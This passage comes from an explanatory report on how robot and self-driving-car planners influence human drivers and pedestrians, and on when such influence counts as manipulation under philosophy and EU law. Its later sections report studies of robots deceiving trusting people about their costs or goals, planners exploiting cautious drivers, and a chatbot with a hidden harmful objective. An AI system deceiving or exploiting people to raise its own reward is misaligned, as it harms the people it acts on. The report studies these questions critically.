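People got furthest against the transparent car, and they got further as they grew used to it. The switching car held them back significantly more than the transparent car did ($p < 0.01$). Mun and colleagues call the switching car as effective as pure influence because they found no significant difference between the two ($p = 0.811$), though 30 people may be too few to detect a modest difference.

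People trusted the switching car more than the pure-influence car ($p = 0.0128$, against a corrected threshold of 0.0167), but their median rating of 3 is still on the distrustful side of the scale. Pure influence lowered trust in the car by three points, and switching restored one. People also found the switching car harder to anticipate than the transparent one, and their median discomfort with it was the same as with the pure-influence car.

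The people in this study never drove with the 2025 controller that planned over $\phi$. Mun and colleagues used the pure-influence version to represent unpredictable robots in general, and in simulation it did about as well as a leader-follower planner with an uncertainty bonus. The comparison therefore shows that people lost trust in one unpredictable car, and it's a reasonable guess that they would lose trust in the others too.

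It is also hard to judge how accurately BAIT estimates people's beliefs, because nobody can observe $\phi$ in a real driver. The researchers checked its estimates against values they computed afterwards from the recordings. Those values depend on many of the same assumptions about how beliefs relate to driving, so agreement between the two does not show that drivers hold beliefs of this form.

Finally, they installed the switching version on a small electric vehicle and had it merge ten times in front of another driven by a person, who kept yielding. This shows that the controller can run in real time on a vehicle, but the test is too small to show how drivers would respond over months.

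### Does lasting influence have to be unpredictable?

Mun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of being assertive from that of being unpredictable. In simulation, they gave the car an objective that favoured making drivers sure it would assert itself. This did not make the drivers yield more than they did to a transparent, yielding car. They covered about the same distance against both, 1963 and 1958 respectively, but only 1534 against the car that planned purely for influence. The researchers conclude that the car's influence depends on how predictable it is, not on whether drivers expect it to assert itself or yield.

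Mun and colleagues built that conclusion into the simulated driver. Drawing on the earlier experiments, they programmed it to turn cautious when the entropy of its belief was above 0.75 and aggressive when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for a few seconds. An entropy of 0.70 means being about 81% sure, but the rule does not depend on what the driver is sure of. A simulated driver who is certain that the car will never give way turns aggressive, just like one who is certain that it always will.

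The cost function may also have contributed. With the transparent version's weights, the car's cost is only 0.1 higher when the driver is certain it is a yielder than when the driver is certain it is a pusher, but the cost is over 0.9 while the driver is unsure. A car that drivers already expected to yield would therefore have had little reason to make them unsure in order to convince them it was a pusher.

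An experiment with people suggests the opposite. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times in a row. The sooner they crossed, the more they earned, up to 13 cents a round. The car that started nearer to the bridge had the right of way. If a person forced the self-driving car to back off when it had the right of way, the self-driving car honked. In the next round, it crawled across the bridge, honking, until the person could earn no more than 2 cents. If the person then behaved, it went back to cooperating.

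Of the 31 people who forced this car back at least once, 14 never did it again. In a comparison group, the car always backed off and never retaliated, and all 16 people who forced it back once did so again ($p = 0.0016$). The retaliating car was easy to understand, and its horn announced what it was doing. Cooper and colleagues mention that without the horn, people didn't see why the car was behaving as it did. (They did not test the horn and the retaliation separately, and 17 of the 31 did force the car back again.)

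Drivers who had worked out the leader-follower car in the 36-encounter test did better by passing it, whereas players who had worked out the car at the bridge did better by waiting their turn. The unpredictability bonus keeps people from working the robot out, while retaliation changes which response is best for those who do. Players at the bridge also conceded less, since they only had to let the car take the turn that the rules already gave it.

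*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the robot acts partly at random but tells everyone the odds. At an intersection, a car always nudges forward first if it plans to go, and does so some of the time if it plans to stop. Drivers know this, and they know the car's goal is to make them careful.

In Peng and colleagues' simulation, the car intends to go at 20% of crossings. When it intends to stop, it still nudges forward about 22% of the time, so almost half of all nudges are bluffs. A driver who sees a nudge and fully trusts the announced odds puts the chance of the car going at 53%. The simulated driver trusts them only partly and puts it at 40%. Because a crash is so much worse than a delay, that is just enough to make waiting as good as driving on. There were no collisions, and the simulated drivers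 waited at 38% of crossings, compared with the 20% that the researchers calculate for a car that never bluffs.

This kind of influence could in principle last, because the driver has no hidden rule left to discover. But the simulation fixed the driver's trust at 0.6. A real driver who had seen several cars nudge forward and then stop might trust the next nudge less, and under this method no nudge works once trust falls below a minimum level. Peng and colleagues list tests with people and trust that changes over time as future work.

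### Drivers on real roads

None of these experiments followed the same drivers over weeks of ordinary traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by using recordings of Waymo's cars in American cities. When human drivers cut in front of the autonomous car, they accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres, about 2 metres less than in front of human-driven cars. One possible explanation is that drivers have learned that the autonomous car gives way. But the recordings don't show whether any driver had met such a car before. The autonomous car also keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may itself encourage people to cut in.

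People may adapt less when they have to learn a robot's behaviour for themselves. In an overtaking experiment reported in *In the driver's mind* (2024), participants were not told how the automated oncoming car would behave, and they overtook no differently when they met it. The paper cites two earlier studies in which drivers did accept shorter gaps in front of automated cars, but in both, the researchers had described the cars' behaviour beforehand.

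That matters for how quickly influence would fade outside the laboratory. Every car in a fleet can run the same planner, so drivers can learn how it behaves from any of the cars, or from each other, even if they never meet the same car 36 times.

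## What happens to robots that never push?

A designer could avoid these contests by building a robot that never tries to change what people do. It would forecast where everyone is going, keep out of their way and wait for a clear path. But in a crowd the robot may never find a clear path, even if people would have been willing to make room. And once people learn that it always gives way, they can make it wait whenever they like.

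### Frozen in a crowd

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

Uncertainty about where people will walk seems the obvious reason such a robot gets stuck. Suppose its estimate of a walker's speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Its forecast of the walker's position five seconds ahead then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres, so the robot must avoid a stretch about 6 metres long to have a 95% chance of missing them. A dozen such stretches can easily fill a room. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts more precise.

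That works in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts of each person would not solve the problem. If four people, each half a metre across, walk abreast and evenly spaced down a corridor 4 metres wide, they leave five gaps of 40 centimetres, counting those beside the walls. A robot 60 centimetres wide can't get through. If the two people in the middle each moved 15 centimetres aside, the gap between them would grow to 70 centimetres, and most people would move that far without thinking. A forecast that correctly predicts where the four will walk if the robot stays put can still miss the gap that would open if it came forward. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) treats uncertainty as one cause of freezing, but accepts that removing it is not enough.

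Trautman's remedy is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's:

$$p(\mathbf{f}_R, \mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(\mathbf{f}_R, \mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_n)\; p(\mathbf{f}_R \mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\mathbf{f}_i \mid z)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_R$ is the robot's whole path, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is person $i$'s, and $z$ is what the robot has observed so far. Each $p(\mathbf{f}_i \mid z)$ is a forecast for one person alone. The factor $\psi$ is close to zero for any combination of paths that brings two of the walkers too close together, so in the likely combinations every path bends a little to avoid the others. The robot takes its next move from these. Its own path bends along with everyone else's, whereas Sadigh's planner commits first and leaves the others to adapt.

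Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, with people crossing in all directions. At densities near one person per square metre, a cooperative planner that also modelled where diners might be heading did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that one, and about twice as often as the basic cooperative planner. The second comparison is probably the fairer test of cooperation, because the first may partly reflect better guesses about where people were going.

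These results suggest that a timid robot can be dangerous as well as slow. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room swerved so far out of the diners' way that it hit a wall, while the diners themselves were walking between one another.

Hardly anyone loses from this kind of influence. The people in the corridor each give up 15 centimetres of space, as they would for another pedestrian, and the robot gets through instead of blocking the way. A rule against any reliance on people's reactions would forbid this kind of influence too.

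### Playing chicken with a car that always brakes

At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to analyse what happens when the car is automated. He treats crossing the street as a game of *chicken*, in which each side does best if the other gives way and both do badly if neither does. These payoffs are invented, with the pedestrian's first:

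| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −1000, −1000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The pedestrian is better off stepping out if the chance that the car keeps going is below about 1 in 1,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 100, the pedestrian should wait. If automated cars fail to stop 1 time in 100,000, the pedestrian should step out every time, and the car's best response is to brake. This reverses the leader-follower game from the merge, because the pedestrian now commits first, anticipating how the car will respond.

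Since automated cars are risk-averse by design, Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity, according to a summary from his university, UC Santa Cruz. He expects this to slow the cars down in cities, which may put people off using them. Pedestrians would benefit from cars that always yield, though, and he thinks the change could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

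Manufacturers also have legal reasons to make cars yield. According to the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, a car that hits a pedestrian creates enormous legal trouble for its maker, and Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles.

The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, a condition highlighted in The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. With the numbers above, pedestrians who couldn't tell should keep waiting until about nine cars in ten were automated. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes white Jaguars with whirring cameras on their roofs.

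In the bridge game run by Cooper and colleagues, most people took advantage of a car that always backed off. Of the 18 people who met it, 16 forced it back at least once. One of them called the car "completely submissive" and said they had just done whatever was best for themselves. In this group, 32% described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was. These players earned more for crossing sooner and couldn't get hurt, so the game probably encouraged them to push harder than they would on a street.

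The more realistic evidence discussed earlier is mixed. Drivers cut in closer in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven ones, but people in the overtaking experiment treated an unfamiliar automated car like any other. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* adds an anecdote on each side, one from a driver who admits to exploiting the cars and one from a local resident who thinks they have become "15% more aggressive".

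### Punishing people who push in

In the crosswalk game, a car could make pedestrians wait again by failing to stop 1 time in 500. No one should accept a car that runs people over to save its passengers time, so a safe car needs a milder threat to discourage bullying.

Cooper and colleagues use delay. Their *Stackelberg punishment* is a leader-follower plan with a cap on what the other person can gain:

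$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \le \theta$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the car's policy, $M(\pi_R)$ is the person's best reply to it, and $V_R$ and $V_H$ are the expected payoffs of the car and the person. The car maximizes its own expected payoff while holding the person's to $\theta$ or less. The harshest punishment in the bridge game would have been to block the person indefinitely. With $\theta$ set at 2 cents, the car blocked them for 18 seconds and then finished crossing.

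Besides discouraging repeat bullying, the possibility of punishment seems to have improved people's opinion of their own conduct. In the group that could be punished, 73% called their own driving fair, and 85% still called the car's driving fair.

Without the cap, the formula becomes the ordinary leader-follower problem. In this game, the solution is for the car to take the bridge first every time, even when the person has the right of way. So the calculation that protects the car from bullies would also make it a bully. The researchers prevented this with a separate, hand-written rule for when the car could punish.

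The scheme would be harder to use on a public road. A car that blocks one driver for 18 seconds also blocks everyone behind that driver, and it can punish the right person later only if it recognises them.

### Assertive cars on public roads

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for extreme politeness. By December 2025, the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Ludwick said that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human would drive around the truck, and Waymo's cars now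 do too.

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which relays reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, describes Waymos that start rolling before a pedestrian has fully cleared the crosswalk. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo took him "off guard" by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. A passenger who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car was happier, and now finds that Waymos manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

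Ludwick's reason supports some of these moves better than others. Driving around the truck helps everyone waiting behind the car, but rolling forward behind a pedestrian saves the passenger perhaps a second and frightens the pedestrian.

Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. If that is right, it is another argument for assertiveness, because a car too timid for people to use can't prevent any crashes. But the figure does not separate the newer driving style from the older one, so it doesn't show whether assertiveness has made the cars more or less safe. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services.

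Tesla lets the person in the car choose a driving profile for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a human driver must supervise. In autumn 2025, the company added a profile named Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next fastest profile, Hurry, according to release notes quoted by Electrek. Sloth is at the other extreme. According to ITHome's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, a Chinese news report from August 2026, the five profiles also affect how often the car overtakes, and Tesla has replaced the owner's own speed cap with them. Tesla says it aims to match the driving to the preferences of the people inside the car, but nearby drivers, who have preferences too, cannot choose the profile.

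These descriptions cover how the cars drive, but neither company's statement explains how the software chooses its moves. A shorter minimum gap or a higher target speed would make a car more assertive even without a model of how people respond. Waymo's researchers trained such a model in 2021, but that does not show that the company's robotaxis use one to plan.

American regulators have focused on broken rules and immediate danger. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla about the mode in October 2025, after drivers posted that it could exceed speed limits. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. Claims Journal (2025) quotes the agency's reminder that the human behind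 the wheel is "fully responsible". Police in Parker, Colorado, also held the driver responsible when a Tesla was doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and its driver blamed the system, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

California took stronger action against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The ban followed similar incidents in May and a June recall of nearly 3,900 cars, according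 to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes another recall later in November, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

The department's stated concern was that the cars kept entering active construction zones. A cautious car that misread the cones could do the same, so the ban should not be read as a judgment on assertive driving. But the patrol incident does show why a robot needs to know more than whether it can get through, because police who hold back traffic are not negotiating over who goes first.

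No regulator in these cases limited how much a car may make other people brake, wait or move over. The freezing problem shows that a robot among people must sometimes count on them to make room, and the crosswalk game shows why it may be at a disadvantage if it always yields. Neither is a reason to put the passenger's time ahead of the pedestrian's. A designer has to decide separately how to weigh the two, for instance by adding a courtesy term that penalizes the robot for inconveniencing others.

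## When does influencing people become manipulating or exploiting them?

A car that pulls in ahead of a driver and makes them brake has influenced that driver, but most people wouldn't call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Most of their examples come from advertising, apps and personal relationships, and their definitions differ on which of the manoeuvres that planners have found count as manipulation.

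### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their choice. The weaknesses can be biases that most people share, such as going along with the crowd, or one person's particular fears and needs.

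Manipulation is hidden, unlike persuasion and coercion. *Persuasion* offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves. *Coercion* restricts their options until the only sensible choice is the one the coercer intends. People usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them, but a manipulated person finds out later, if at all.

A *nudge* changes the setting in which people choose so that they choose differently, without blocking any option. *Robotic Nudges*, by Borenstein and Arkin, gives the example of cash machines that return the card before the money, so that fewer people leave the card behind. Susser and colleagues consider only some nudges manipulative. A nutrition label isn't manipulative because it informs people, but putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it uses a bias that people don't notice. They add that this doesn't make it wrong, since the benefit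 may outweigh the harm.

The harm they have in mind is mainly to *autonomy*, a person's ability to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it. For robot cars, that evidence would have to come from drivers, but the driving experiments described earlier measured things like speed, distance and trust instead.

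### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Someone being guilt-tripped may know exactly what the other person is doing. Susser and colleagues would call this an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. Klenk accepts that dropping the secrecy requirement creates a problem. If people go along with open influence willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

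He answers that manipulators don't care whether they give people reasons, which he calls the *indifference view* in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024). On this view, manipulation is influence that aims at some goal by a method that wasn't chosen in order to show the person reasons. One of his examples is a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win votes. The influence needs to have a function, but nobody has to intend to manipulate. For example, a video site's recommendation system can manipulate people by picking whatever keeps them watching.

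By this standard, nearly every response-based planner manipulates people. It ranks moves by the robot's reward, which includes nothing for showing a driver a good reason to yield. Dragan's robot arm, which moved so that onlookers could recognise its goal, is one of the few exceptions. Klenk admits that he still needs a way to avoid labelling too many generative AI systems manipulative, and the same problem arises with robots.

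The view is still useful for comparing human-response models. In Sadigh's best-reply model, a robot can change what drivers do only by changing what is best for them, so any move that works in the model gives the driver a reason to respond. But if drivers flinch and brake at a sudden swerve even when braking does them no good, a neural network trained on people's behaviour can learn this and the planner can use it.

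### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use, but doesn't settle on a single definition. The merge from the start of this report illustrates each dimension.

| Dimension | Meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing a person would raise the system's reward | The car scores 5 if the driver brakes and 2 if it drops behind |
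| Intent | The system plans how its behaviour will affect an objective | The planner compares the driver's predicted reactions |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | The driver sees the car move but not how it chose the move |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted | The driver scores 3 instead of 5 |

Intent is often hard to establish because many AI systems have no explicit plan that researchers can inspect, but a response-based planner does. Carroll and colleagues describe a basic definition by their co-author Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees it and benefits from it. The merging car meets all four conditions for the driver's braking, but not for the driver's loss of 2 points, because the car doesn't benefit from that loss. This is a technical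 sense of intent, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

They think that manipulation probably requires covertness. In their scheme, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what has to be hidden. A driver may not know how the car's software makes decisions, or even that software is driving. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

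### Four manoeuvres and a disclosure test

One practical check is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A car's manoeuvre doesn't depend on secrecy if it would still work on a driver who knew what the car was trying to achieve and how it would react to anything they did.

| Manoeuvre | Would it survive disclosure? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ahead of a driver | Yes, unless the car is bluffing | Imposition |
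| Backing up to let a driver cross first | Yes | Invitation |
| Blocking two lanes so that a driver uses the third | Yes | Mild coercion |
| Keeping people unsure what the robot will do | Often not | Manipulation |

Even a driver who knows that the car is merging because it expects them to brake will brake, because the car is moving into their path. Sadigh's planner even assumes that the driver knows its plan. Under Carroll and colleagues' scheme, the merge would count as coercion because the driver is aware of the influence and hasn't agreed to it. That word seems too strong for a few seconds of braking, so "imposition" fits better. According to Susser and colleagues, some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and an assertive merge could be manipulation under that definition.

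The answer changes if the car is bluffing. A safe car will abort the merge if the driver doesn't slow down, so a driver who knew that could ignore the car's attempt to merge. A safe car's influence may therefore depend on people not knowing how safe it is. In Millard-Ball's crosswalk game, pedestrians know the car will yield, so they step into the road.

If a car backs up at an intersection to let another driver go first, the manoeuvre would probably work better if the driver were told the reason for it, and it lets the driver go sooner. Of the definitions above, only the indifference view counts against it, because the planner chose to reverse for the effect on the driver rather than to show them that the way was clear.

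Blocking two lanes leaves the driver one way past, which matches the definition of coercion. The coercion is mild as long as using the third lane barely inconveniences the driver. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that can hand people an object but can't take it back, so they have to keep it.

Deliberate unpredictability comes closest to manipulation. Someone who knew that the drone with the uncertainty bonus would always give way could have kept walking, so its influence depended on people not knowing this. But even this doesn't fully fit Susser and colleagues' definition, because slowing down when you can't tell what a machine will do is sensible, and it's hard to call that a weakness in how people decide.

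Unpredictable behaviour doesn't always require secrecy. Peng and colleagues proposed a car that announces how often it bluffs, and in simulation it still made drivers wait more often.

An experiment with chatbots shows how much some influence depends on secrecy. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures. The disclosures also warned people that the model could be manipulative, so some of the difference may come from general distrust rather than from knowing the particular tactics.

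Influence can pass the disclosure test and still be harmful. The test can show that influence depends on secrecy, but not whether people are free to ignore it. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people may be unable to resist a social robot even when they understand what it is doing, because lifelike movement and expressions trigger instinctive reactions. Similarly, a driver who knows that a car swerves to make people flinch may flinch anyway.

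### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when all of these conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
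3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The prohibitions started to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret them. The guidelines are meant to help authorities apply the Act consistently but are not binding, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

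According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, so the word "purposefully" would not exempt a car whose designers never set out to manipulate anyone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses the same idea of intent as Carroll and colleagues, which separates a systematic pattern of influence from an accident. A planner that searches for moves that make drivers yield would count as purposeful in that sense.

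The harm threshold excludes much more. An ordinary merge delays a driver by a few seconds and doesn't stop them from making an informed decision. Backing up and blocking lanes don't hide anything important either. Deliberate unpredictability could impair people's decisions, but the ban would cover it only if it also made significant harm, such as a crash, reasonably likely. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle-safety law, so it isn't clear that the ban would apply to self-driving cars.

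The Act also prohibits some ways of exploiting vulnerable people. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* mentions vulnerabilities related to age or disability. Cautious driving isn't a vulnerability of this kind, although some people may drive cautiously because of age or disability.

### Robots that mislead people who trust them

An assertive merge influences other drivers openly, but giving people a false belief can also help a robot achieve its objective. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who have to infer a robot's objective from its actions.

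In the main example, a person and a robot set a table together over two rounds. In each round, only one of them can carry plates, and no more than two. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for their own effort. The penalty for carrying $u$ plates in a round is $0.2u^2$ points for the robot and $0.25u^2$ for the person, so each scores higher if the other does the work.

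The person doesn't know that the robot's cost per unit of effort is 0.2. A second plate adds one point but three units of effort, because $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$, so a straightforward robot would carry two plates whenever its cost was below one third. If the robot brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and takes over in the next round.

| | Plates the robot carries | Plates the person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
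|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts as if the person knew its cost | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot takes advantage of trust | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by pretending to struggle, while the person loses 2 and the table ends up with one fewer plate. The deception comes from maximising the robot's reward with a model of how people learn, even though the designer didn't program the robot to deceive anyone.

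Losey and Sadigh compared the trusting person with a suspicious one, who realises that the robot may be trying to mislead them. If the suspicious person already thinks the robot's cost is probably low, one plate doesn't convince them otherwise, and the robot carries all four. But if they start with no idea whether the cost is high or low, their suspicion doesn't help, and they are as badly off as the trusting person.

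This is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, which includes planting false beliefs. It also fails the disclosure test, because a person who knew the robot's real cost would leave the plates to the robot.

A robot can mislead someone and still leave them better off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it put little weight on reaching the goal. The person took over, and both got better results than under the two other planning methods. This would count as manipulation under a definition based on hidden influence, but not under one based on harm.

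Losey and Sadigh also tested misleading behaviour on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pole balanced. One version of the robot always helped, while the other began by unbalancing the pole so that people would get more involved. They became more active ($t(9) = 4.8$, $p < 0.001$), but the pole stayed up for less time ($t(9) = 3.1$, $p < 0.05$).

The volunteers felt they understood both robots about equally well, but their agreement that the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole up fell from 5.60 with the first robot to 3.45 with the second, on a scale from 1 to 7. Losey and Sadigh say that the second robot had misled them. The volunteers were partly right to doubt that it shared their goal, because it was also rewarded for making them do more. The robot's initial pushes followed a simple rule inspired by the model, so the study shows that such behaviour can mislead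 people, but not that a planner would find it while working with a real person.

Losey and Sadigh suggest using such methods in rehabilitation, where robots that help too much can keep patients from doing the work themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully consent to influence. A patient could agree in advance to a robot that sometimes withholds help, without knowing exactly when, whereas the person carrying plates has not agreed to be influenced at all.

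### What people think of it

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to judge misleading behaviour in an imaginary rescue team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a team member who needs to get through a locked door but has no key blocks a teammate's usual path, so that the teammate has to open the door and take a less efficient route. This is similar to blocking two lanes so that a driver moves into the third.

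Participants were ambivalent when one human did this to another. They were more supportive when a robot did it to a human, and about 60% approved when a human did it to a robot. Chakraborti and Kambhampati think people were probably making allowances for the robot's limited abilities. Support fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out. Across all the scenarios, which included lies, most people were clearly for or clearly against.

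The results are weak evidence about influencing strangers on a road, because blocking the path in the scenario helped a shared rescue effort, while a merging car mainly serves its passenger. The question may also have confused people, since it asked whether it was fine to provide "untrue information", and blocking a path doesn't involve any. The closest evidence from driving comes from the experiment by Mun and colleagues, in which people reported distrust towards the pure-influence car.

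### When caution costs more

Open influence can still take advantage of someone. *Exploitation* here means gaining from a person's caution, trust or predictability in a way that leaves them worse off. The earlier merging example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it.

If the robot moves a distance $m$ into the lane of a driver with caution $k$, the driver's penalties for braking and for the crowding that remains add up to a loss of

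$$L = \frac{8km^2}{1+k}$$

A robot that knows $k$ treats a cautious driver and a bold one very differently.

| | Cautious driver ($k = 3$) | Bold driver ($k = 1/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best intrusion | 1 | 0.67 |
| Robot's reward | 5.5 | 2 |
| Driver's loss | 6 | 0.89 |
| Driver's loss if the robot always stopped at 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| Driver's loss if they refused to brake | 24 | 1.19 |

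The cautious driver loses almost seven times as much as the bold one. Some of the difference would exist anyway, because the same intrusion bothers a cautious driver more. If the robot went two thirds of the way in with both, the cautious driver would lose 2.67 points. The other 3.33 points come from the robot taking more of the lane because it predicts that this driver will make room.

The robot's reward doesn't account for the driver's loss, although it includes a penalty for crowding that sounds considerate. A cautious driver removes most of the crowding by braking, so the penalty restrains the robot least around the people who mind crowding most.

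A more accurate model can make this worse. If a robot assumes everyone has $k = 1/3$, the cautious driver loses 2.67 points. If it then learns during the encounter that this driver is cautious, as Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 planner was designed to do, the driver loses 6 points, while the robot gains from the better model.

Whether a driver is worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing this baseline involves value judgements, especially for effects on people's beliefs or preferences. The choice hardly matters here. The cautious driver would lose nothing if the car stayed out of the lane, and 0.84 points if it treated them as a moving obstacle.

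### Replies and rejoinders

The driver's freedom to refuse is a better defence of the robot when the driver is bold than when the driver is cautious. In the model, a bold driver loses 1.19 points by refusing to brake and 0.89 by braking, while a cautious driver loses 24 points by refusing and 6 by braking. The freedom to refuse is therefore almost useless to the cautious driver, whom the robot was already treating more harshly. Refusing over many encounters might help the cautious driver, but only if the robot detects the refusals and changes its behaviour.

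Human drivers also do this. They merge assertively, and some take advantage of people who look timid. Borenstein and Arkin accept that robots may come to behave much as people do, but argue that what is acceptable between people isn't automatically acceptable from a robot. They compare this to how a parent may offer a child a reward for good behaviour but a stranger may not. So the defender has to show that the robot has the same relationship to other drivers as a human driver has. There are at least three reasons to doubt that it does.

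One difference between robot cars and human drivers is scale. Suppose a company runs 4,000 cars that each merge 50 times a day, and a fifth of the drivers they merge in front of are cautious. If all the cars use the same planner, cautious drivers give up extra room 40,000 times a day. A pushy human driver affects far fewer people, and different human drivers push in different ways. Borenstein and Arkin note that a designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's. This also makes it easier to hold the designer responsible and to correct all the cars at once.

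Another concern is that the influence isn't reciprocal. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people expect to be about as vulnerable as whoever they are dealing with, while social robots influence people without being open to the same social influence. An angry look may embarrass a driver who cuts in, but it has no effect on a planner that doesn't model it. The argument applies less to cars than to robots with faces and voices, because people can still influence a car by moving into its path.

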